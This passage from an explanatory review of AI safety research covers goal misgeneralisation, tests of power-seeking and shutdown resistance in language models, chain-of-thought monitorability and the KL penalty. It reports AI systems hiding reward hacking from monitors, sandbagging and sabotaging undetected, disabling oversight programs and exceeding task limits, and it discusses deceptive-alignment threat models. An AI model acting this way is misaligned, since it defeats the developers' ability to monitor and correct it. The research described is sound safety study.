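If reward doesn't automatically become the goal, a system may learn some other goal that earned the same reward during training. When the system pursues that goal in new situations where it no longer matches the reward, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in the reward, it can happen even when the reward is exactly right.

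*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, describes the best-known demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. The system earned its reward for getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted. But the coin was always at the far right of the level, so running to that end worked just as well.

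The researchers then tested the trained system on levels with the coin in a random place. It still jumped the pits and dodged the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skill at the game but was pursuing the wrong goal. A system that had just been confused by the new levels would have got stuck or died.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just a few per cent of the training levels, the system ignored it much less often. If 2% of 100,000 levels have a misplaced coin, for example, a policy that always runs right misses the reward in many of those 2,000 levels, while a policy that follows the coin collects it. In the original training set, both policies earned the same reward, so training did not favour either one, and the network learned whichever was easier.

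The fix requires someone to notice that the coin is always at the right-hand end, which is obvious in hindsight in CoinRun. But in a system that works with people, "the user is better off" and "the user says they are better off" might coincide in nearly all the training data, and developers may not have examples in which the two differ.

In another game from the same study, the system earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key worked well. In tests with plenty of keys and few chests, the system kept collecting keys it had no use for. Much like the therapist in Marklund and colleagues' example, it had come to value something that was only a means, although here the designers had rewarded only the opening of chests.

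None of the behavior in these experiments was dangerous. The experiments show that a competent policy can pursue something its designers never rewarded, but not that the learned goal is usually harmful or reaches far into the future. A game character that heads for the right-hand side of the screen has no plan that shutdown would interrupt. The worry applies to a system that has long-term aims, knows enough to see that people might stop it, and has some way to prevent that.

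### Do RL-trained language models seek power?

If outcome training made power-seeking more likely, language models trained by RL should show more of it than others. Yufei He and colleagues set out to test this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They wrote InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios about behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. They then compared models trained directly on outcomes, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. In one case, a model asked to make money began to pursue self-replication. But models from different companies also differ in size, data and safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RL.

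Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided much of this problem by following a single model through its training. OLMo-3-7B-Think has public copies saved at many stages. The researchers gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 of these copies, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning. Some of the results were:

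| Stage of training | Instrumental responses (%) |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0 |
| After training on preferences | 38.2 |
| RLVR, step 50 | 38.2 |
| RLVR, step 175 | 34.2 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1 |
| RLVR, step 275 | 38.2 |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4 |
| Final model | 11.8 |

The final model gave fewer instrumental responses than the model that had only imitated examples. Responses changed from instrumental to non-instrumental in thirteen scenarios and the other way in three. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental responses fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages. These results count against the prediction that more RL always leads to more instrumental behaviour.

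The evidence for an early rise during RLVR is weak, although Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline. Most of the increase came from preference training, before RLVR began. The peak at step 200 is only six scenarios above the level at the start of RLVR, and the checkpoints on either side are no higher than that level. Judging was also least reliable at step 200, where a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses, compared with 88% for the final model.

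The decline is clearer, but it may not reflect a change in goals. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. RLVR often makes a model reason for longer, so the later copies may have reached the limit before they proposed anything. The training could also have made the model less likely to write down instrumental reasoning without changing what it would do, as Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, extra resources or longer operation would do little to help a model earn rewards for correct mathematics or code. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that run businesses or networks for months. Rewards that a model can earn by cheating seem riskier, since they led to wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's 2025 experiment.

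The wording of a scenario can have a far larger effect than the training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short endings to each InstrumentalEval scenario. One encouraged the model to preserve its ability to finish the task, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned to follow instructions, 81.7% of responses were instrumental with the first ending and 2.8% with the second.

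The version of Qwen3 tuned for long reasoning was not consistently worse than the instruction-following version. With the encouraging ending, it gave more instrumental responses at 4 billion parameters (81.7% against 71.8%) and fewer at 30 billion (73.2% against 81.7%). Some of the original scenarios also encourage the behaviour they are used to measure. In one, a model organising a climate conference is asked how it would deal with sceptics and told to include steps that people might not notice straight away, so a model that suggests something underhand may just be answering the question.

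Rates are much lower in more realistic tests. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models ordinary office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and a forbidden shortcut. In one task, a cost-control program is about to stop a training run. The agent can save its work and request an extension, or it can disable the program. The models took such shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 attempts. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases.

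The experiment varied one condition at a time. Calling the task critical made little difference. Blocking the approved method, so that the shortcut was the only way to finish, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This is some evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because the agents tried another route more often when the usual one was blocked. But the user had given them that goal, and an agent that overvalued its assigned task would behave the same way as one that wanted to survive. The study also didn't compare training methods.

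In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and looked for attempts to gain resources, evade oversight or avoid termination. After correcting for errors by the automatic judge, they estimated rates of 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. When they explicitly asked for power-seeking, their test detected it every time, so it can at least recognise obvious cases. Other problems were more common, including specification gaming and resistance to having a goal changed. Such resistance is close to the desire preservation that Gallow's analysis predicts, so the low rates aren't entirely reassuring.

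High rates of misbehavior in earlier studies often came from artificial conditions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that models frequently sabotaged their own shutdown in one simple mathematics test, but that a follow-up traced much of this to unclear instructions. A model may also play the part of a rogue AI because a scenario reads like fiction, or behave well because it suspects it is being tested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found two studies of self-preservation and rated their combined evidence as a weak positive. One of them tested 16 models in a situation where a harmful act was the only way for the model to protect its goal. Both studies looked at sudden crises rather than slower strategies, such as hiding an ability or gradually gathering resources.

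We can't yet tell from these tests whether RL makes language models seek power. A convincing comparison would require training copies of one base model on long tasks with different rewards, then testing them all in realistic settings with the same wording. It would also need copies trained only by imitation, because human text includes stories about machines that refuse to be shut down, and a model can learn these without RL.

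### Would learning from experience make AI safer?

Silver and Sutton imagine agents that learn mostly from their own experience over months or years. They accept that this would increase some risks, because people would have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts alone for long periods, but they also expect safety benefits. Byrnes published a detailed reply to their proposal in 2025.

They first argue that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment fails or a pandemic changes daily life, whereas a fixed system can't. Such an agent could also notice that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change it. Byrnes objects that noticing distress is different from caring about it. A hunter pays close attention to what an animal sees and fears in order to kill it. If complaints lower an agent's reward, the agent has as much reason to stop people from complaining or to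 hide the harm as it has to stop doing harm.

Silver and Sutton also argue that people could correct a bad reward gradually. If an agent began making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to a manager who changes a target after seeing employees game it. They admit gradual correction wouldn't guarantee perfect alignment.

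Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works today and expects it to keep working for some time. Developers notice that a boat is going in circles, change the reward and train again. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to avoid being corrected. If an agent wants to make paperclips and knows that its owners will change its reward if it alarms them, it does best by not alarming them. Correction also comes too late for some actions, such as an agent copying itself to computers its owners don't control.

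He applies the same reasoning to the two-level design in which user satisfaction adjusts a learned reward. Suppose the network can combine 100 measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and exam results. If a powerful agent would do something terrible whichever combination it maximised, choosing the combination cleverly doesn't help. Using the user's satisfaction as the final measure leaves the agent free to pressure or manipulate the user. A reward for short-term results would be safer, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main advantage.

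This argument depends on how hard the agent maximises. The language models that looped in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race earned less than half of the best possible visible reward, and a weak optimiser given a combination of health measurements might just recommend more walking. Byrnes is talking about agents that plan better than people do, which would rarely optimise this poorly.

Silver and Sutton expect a third benefit from the slowness of the physical world. Drug trials take time even if AI helps to design the drug, and such delays may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. That is plausible for drugs and materials, but the physical world would slow an agent that only had to break into a data centre much less than one that had to build a factory. An agent can test a new program, search for security flaws or copy files in seconds, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took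 place within three days.

The main factual disagreement is about whether people can keep correcting agents as the agents become more capable. Silver and Sutton expect problems to appear gradually, while there is still time to adjust the reward. Byrnes expects a fairly sharp change once an agent can conceal its plans. Clumsy attempts at deception might appear before then, but he thinks developers would train those away and consider that a success. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix cheating, because a coding agent that fakes its test results is of little use to a customer. That pressure should remove the cheating that customers can detect, but it does much less to remove cheating that they can't.

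They also disagree about which reward could make an agent care about people. Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists, because human brains seem to learn partly by reinforcement and many people are kind. But he says nobody yet knows how to write it down.

Silver, Sutton and Byrnes all have in mind future agents that learn continually and get most of their behaviour from RL. Byrnes excludes today's language models from his harshest predictions because he thinks they take most of their habits from human text. In his view, a chatbot's friendly behaviour is therefore some evidence of how it will act, whereas an agent trained almost entirely on outcomes could learn to appear friendly merely because doing so is rewarded. His argument applies more to language models as developers train them with more RL.

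## Can people still follow how the system reaches its result?

A developer who suspects that a system has learned the wrong goal could look at how it reaches its results. Language models write a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer. This text can help the developer only if people can read it, it is true, and the model uses it to reach the answer. Training that rewards only the result does not require the text to meet any of these conditions.

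### What each kind of training asks of the reasoning

A model trained to imitate worked solutions is scored on every token of its reasoning. An invented abbreviation or a sudden change of language lowers the score, because the people who wrote the solutions didn't write that way. The reasoning therefore stays readable by default. It may still be untrue, since a model can copy the style of an explanation and get its answer some other way.

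A verifier that checks results looks only at the answer. Suppose a problem asks for 17 × 24, and a model answers 408 after each of these chains of thought:

- "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408."
- "17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, which makes 408."
- "I will multiply the numbers carefully."
- A string of symbols that means nothing to a person.

All four attempts earn a reward of 1, so training treats them the same, even though one contains two errors that cancel out and another shows no working. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which shows that reasoning can become harder to follow under this kind of training.

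Outcome rewards favour useful written reasoning on problems that a model can't solve without it. For example, if a model has to write down intermediate results to multiply two six-digit numbers, attempts that include them will succeed more often. But the notes only have to be useful to the model, so a shorthand that people can't read would work just as well.

### Reasoning that the model does not need

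Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what RLVR does to a model's reasoning. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model uses what it writes. They cut the chain of thought short after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its original answer. Then

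$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the shortened chain's probability is from the full chain's. It is 0 when the two are equal. Suppose a model ends up 90% sure of its answer. If it was already 90% sure after the first token, its CIR is 0, and the rest of the reasoning made no difference. If it was 10% sure for the first half of the chain and 90% sure for the second, its CIR is about 0.27, using logarithms to base 2.

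The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with some of its steps missing.

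Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, separately on 40 puzzles and reasoning tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had mostly settled on its answer to those tasks before it wrote any reasoning. On the number puzzle futoshiki, the whole chain of thought of a similarly sized Llama model became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

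The researchers also trained the model to answer directly, to find out whether the reasoning was helping. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly scored about 5 percentage points higher on average, while on the other tasks the model that reasoned scored 18 points higher. Low values on both measures therefore seem to identify tasks on which the model didn't need to reason in writing.

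A little imitation beforehand made a large difference. The researchers took eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out clear solutions. Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then went through the same RL:

| Solutions imitated before RL | CIR after RL | SR after RL |
|---|---|---|
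| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the solutions and reached roughly 50–63% with larger numbers of them. Two examples can't teach a model much about a task, so the model could probably already write clear steps, but the outcome reward had not encouraged it to.

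These results may not apply to the largest models. CIR and SR rose reliably on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On a set of hard mathematics problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SR generally improved during training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also reports that developers commonly train a model on long worked solutions before RLVR. Its title includes the claim that RLVR "spontaneously aligns reasoning", contrary to Yu and colleagues' results. Yu and colleagues show that outcome rewards don't guarantee useful reasoning, but not that they usually destroy it.

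### Reading the reasoning to catch cheating

In 2025 OpenAI tested whether a second language model could catch reward hacking by reading the chain of thought of a model in RL training. This monitor caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions, because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat. OpenAI then penalized thoughts about cheating during training. Hidden cheating still earned the full reward, and with enough training the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor no longer caught it.

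In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how each training decision would affect it. One way to protect monitoring is to hide the chain of thought from whatever assigns the reward. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during RL, but it has also reported that graders scored it by accident in some RL training for recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined that report in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't damaged monitoring.

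Another approach is to reward informative reasoning instead of punishing bad thoughts. Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the ordinary reward, which improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output. This made monitoring easier in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so the model isn't directly rewarded for fooling one. However, a chain of thought can predict exactly what a model will do without giving the real reason.

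### GPT-6 Astra and what came after

Until recently, the evidence on large models was fairly reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. It also found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, but it needs more computation to run.

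Models were also bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study that gave models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. Most of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times. RLVR reduced this control by more than a factor of ten, whereas someone worried about outcome training might expect it to increase control.

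GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better at such tasks. With chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that it hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

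OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. But monitorability also declined in the company's ordinary evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card on a "substantial decrease" from earlier models.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of this improvement could come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning. What it does write can still reveal misbehaviour. In simulated cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra often noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them.

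Outcome rewards can't be assumed to be the only cause of Astra's decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. This design lets a model do more of its thinking without writing anything. Several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

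In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predicted text better after their first stage of training could solve more problems without a chain of thought, and that some design changes had the same effect. It also found that RL and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The RL finding seems to conflict with the March study, but that study measured RLVR in particular, and other kinds of RL may have different effects.

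OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, though it calls both of its measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that, in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. AISI's testing is consistent with OpenAI's forecast. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

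### Learning from AlphaZero

People can sometimes understand an unfamiliar solution by studying the system afterwards. AlphaZero's chess is a good test of this because the system never learned from human games and doesn't explain its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for chess ideas that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

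They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while evaluating a position. They kept directions that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They also tested whether each concept helped another AI system choose better moves, and discarded those that didn't. Finally, they made puzzles from positions that illustrated the remaining concepts.

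In the study, each grandmaster first solved 12 or 16 puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved an equal number of new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened the black king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what it achieved.

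Altogether, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help. The fourth player solved one more puzzle than before. One grandmaster didn't seem to learn a concept about giving up material for space, finding AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missing it in another afterwards. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps out of habit.

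The gains may be real, but the pupils were among the best players in the world, and they learned a few ideas rather than everything the network uses to choose a move. In chess, the researchers could also compare each answer with the choice of a much stronger player. A scientist studying a model's unfamiliar theory may have no similar way to check their understanding.

### Checking without understanding

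For some results, nobody has to follow the reasoning. If a program produces a million-step proof in Lean, the checker can confirm every step, and a mathematician can rely on the theorem without reading the proof. It doesn't matter how the program found the proof or whether the explanation that comes with it is misleading. People still need to read the statement of the theorem, because a correct proof of the wrong statement also passes.

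A long formal proof can leave it unclear why the theorem is true, which a mathematician may still want to know. A checker can confirm only what someone has stated formally. When an agent manages a company's computers for a month, nobody can write down every condition its work should meet, so a readable record of its reasoning is much more valuable for that job than for a proof.

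## Is imitation safer, and can outcome training be kept close to it?

A readable chain of thought can reveal a bad plan, but only after training has produced a system that makes one. Developers could also try to make such plans less likely through training. A system that imitates people should pick up their ordinary limits and scruples, along with their faults. But people also want systems that outperform them, so researchers have looked for ways to train on outcomes while keeping a system close to what people do or approve of.

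### Would a good imitator cause a catastrophe?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Imitation training makes a system more like the people it copies, so the better the training works, the less likely this outcome becomes.

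The same two researchers had argued, with Michael Osborne, that an advanced RL agent would probably try to take control of its reward. They consider such agents far more dangerous than imitators because training selects an RL agent's actions for reward, so the agent can understand what people want and still do something else. An imitator that understands people better will copy them more accurately.

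In most of the opposing arguments that Cohen and Hutter examine, some part of the imitator pursues its own goals. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that a system able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the part that does this planning gains control over people because it finds that this is the best way to reach its goals.

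They reply that a planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose an imitator predicts the emails of a factory manager who wants to buy computers. It may work out a plan the manager could follow, but it uses the plan only to predict the manager's next word, and nobody has explained why it would carry out a plan of its own. The plan also has to be only as good as a person's. People are a bit lazy and settle for good enough, so an imitator that worked out the best possible plan would predict the manager badly. If someone connected the imitator to a real email account, it would send messages like an ordinary manager's, and those would have real effects.

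Another argument is based on deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Suppose training happens to produce a network containing a subagent, a part with goals of its own. The subagent realises that training will change it if the network predicts badly, so it makes the network imitate people well until training ends, then uses the network's outputs to pursue its own goals. Tests during training can't distinguish this network from an honest imitator.

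Cohen and Hutter give two main replies:

- **The subagent has no reason to believe all this.** It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that later outputs will affect the world. But it exists only because it helps with predictions, and each prediction is over before its output has any effect. A subagent that considered nothing beyond the current calculation would do the job just as well.
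- **Training would wear the subagent away.** The network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do, since it has to imitate people during training. The subagent's only job is then to approve that part's answer every time, which a fixed "yes" could do equally well. Training keeps adjusting the parameters to improve predictions, and the subagent can't protect its own, because approving is its only safe choice.

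The first reply seems weaker for language models than for other imitators, because their training data includes a lot about how developers train and use language models. Cohen and Hutter would answer that knowing about the world is different from modelling one's own effects on it. The second reply doesn't depend on what the subagent believes, but Cohen and Hutter are less sure of it because it depends on the network's design. The argument becomes more complicated, for example, if the subagent and the imitating part share parameters. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involved RL agents, so that paper gives little direct support for a claim about imitators.

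A more basic weakness of the argument from history is that nobody has ever had the means to control all of humanity, so there are no data on what people would do with that power. Many people want more wealth and power, and some rulers have taken as much as they could. An imitator that gained powers no person has had would be in a situation its training data don't cover. This weakens the claim that an imitator wouldn't seize control more than the claim that it wouldn't cause extinction, since even a tyrant usually wants subjects. But a permanent tyranny would also be a catastrophe, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only extinction.

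Much of an imitator's safety may therefore come from having roughly human abilities. That protection would shrink if a company ran a million fast copies that worked together, even if each behaved like an ordinary person.

### The KL penalty

Leading language models are no longer pure imitators, so the argument that imitators are safe does not automatically apply to them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as RL agents that developers keep close to a base model with a KL penalty. That is slightly too broad, since some versions of GRPO leave the penalty out.

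With the penalty, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward for an action or a whole answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually an imitator, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same. It is large when the new policy often does something the reference almost never does. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to

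$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

In the station example, suppose the reference policy copies the town's 70–30 split between the slower and faster roads, but also drives through the garden once in a million trips. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy takes the faster, 9-minute road about 90% of the time and the garden route about 0.006% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it drives through the garden on almost every trip. The penalty can keep the garden route rare, but only if the engineer sets $\beta$ high enough.

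If the reference policy never drove through the garden, an agent that did so even occasionally would get an infinite penalty. This would prevent the agent from doing anything the trusted drivers never do if the reference policy were the drivers themselves. In a real system, the reference policy is a model of the drivers, and it has to predict what they would do in situations that were not in its training data.

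### When the reference has to guess

Cohen and colleagues' paper shows that this difference can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose the trusted people never press a certain button, but a model trained to imitate them presses it 1% of the time because of uncertainty about what they would do. An RL agent that also presses it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from the people. Good imitation training makes the model cover everything people do, but the model may still give some probability to actions they would never take.

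The main theorem concerns a Bayesian predictor, an idealised imitator that considers many explanations of its data. It gives each explanation a weight based on how simple it is and how well it has predicted the data so far. Consider two explanations:

- People will go on acting as they always have.
- People will go on acting as they always have until some simple event happens for the first time, and will then do whatever maximises the reward.

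The event hasn't happened yet, so both explanations fit the data equally well. The second is slightly more complicated, so it starts with less weight. If describing the extra condition and the reward takes 20 bits, the second explanation has about $2^{-20}$, or one millionth, of the first one's weight, and a careful predictor can't reduce that to zero.

An RL agent can exploit this small weight by starting to maximise the reward when the event happens. The predictor soon gives most of its weight to the second explanation and predicts that the agent will continue. The total KL divergence is therefore at most about $20 \ln 2 = 13.9$, however long the agent goes on. A penalty strict enough to prevent this would also prevent much useful behaviour.

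More data would help very little. The simplest event that has never happened gets more complicated as people do more things, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after their developers have collected enormous amounts of data.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original base model wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent's policy could depart from the base model by a total KL divergence of at most 10 or 20 per conversation.

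The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and short turns fit more replies into the 256-token limit. The agent with a budget of 20 also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit in even more. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching better than the budget-10 agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the budget-20 agent's in 88.7%.

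With a divergence budget of 10, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty lines were about as common as in shorter ones when the budget was 10, and more common when it was 20. Developers who check only the average divergence per token could miss this, because the average falls as the conversation gets longer.

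The experiment supports the claim that an RL agent can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't show an agent waiting for a new event and then maximising its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak for that. Mixtral also only loosely resembles a Bayesian predictor. Even so, the result could help explain the over-optimisation curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

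### Asking for help when unsure

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference policy. It keeps several plausible explanations of how the trusted person behaves and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of those explanations. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

Suppose two explanations are plausible. On an ordinary road, one predicts that the driver turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the other predicts 60% and 40%. The minimums are 60% for left and 30% for right, so the system asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. At a flooded junction, the first predicts that the driver goes through the water 90% of the time and turns back 10%, while the second predicts that the driver always turns back. The minimums are 0% for going through and 10% for turning back, so the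 system asks for help 90% of the time and never drives into the water by itself.

If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the minimum is never higher than the person's real probability, so staying close to this reference is at least as strict as staying close to the person. Cohen and colleagues call the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do." An earlier theorem shows that the requests for help eventually become rare.

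The method needs far too much computation to run exactly, and no one has found a good approximation, so the researchers could not test it. Training several models and taking the lowest probability would be a simple approximation, but it could fail if all the models made the same mistake, such as ruling out the same true possibility. The method also needs a person available to answer, as DAgger does.

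### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor's quantilisation, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, limits how hard a system optimises. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks the actions by expected reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015).

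With $q = 0.1$, the quantiliser picks at random from the best tenth of actions. Suppose the trusted distribution contains 100,000 equally likely actions, 10 of which would cause serious harm. Picking at random from all 100,000 would cause harm 1 time in 10,000. In the worst case, all 10 harmful actions are among the 10,000 in the best tenth, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in the reward, and the quantiliser causes harm 1 time in 1,000. A system that maximised the reward would cause harm every time if one of the harmful actions had the highest score.

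In general, if the trusted distribution gives an action the probability $p(a)$, the quantiliser's probability is at most $p(a)/q$. Every kind of harm therefore becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely, and if $C(a)$ is the cost of an action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[C] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[C]$$

as long as costs are never negative. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful, or even what the costs are. This also limits rare actions more directly than a KL budget does. With a budget of 13.9, an agent can take a one-in-a-million action every time, while a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ takes it at most once in 100,000 times.

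MIRI also considers whether a quantiliser might build a maximiser to do its work. An agent that only wants a good enough result might do this, because a maximiser would certainly provide one. But if people very rarely build maximisers, the action has a very low probability under the trusted distribution, and the quantiliser can raise that probability at most tenfold.

The guarantee is weaker over many decisions. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision, the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 independent decisions is about 63%, compared with about 10% if actions were drawn from the trusted distribution. The guarantee is weaker still for harm that takes several steps. Suppose a harm requires three steps in a row, and people take each step 1 time in 100, so they cause the harm 1 time in a million. If the system quantilises each step separately, each could become ten times as likely,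 which would raise the chance of harm to 1 in 1,000. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice of trusted distribution.

Quantilisation also gives up the rare, excellent solutions that make outcome-directed search useful. TTT-Discover looked for the best of 25,600 attempts. A quantiliser that selective would have a $q$ of about 1 in 25,600. It could multiply the 1-in-10,000 risk in the example by up to 25,600, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Quantilisation suits tasks where a good result is enough and a terrible one is unacceptable.

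### Rewarding steps that a judge approves
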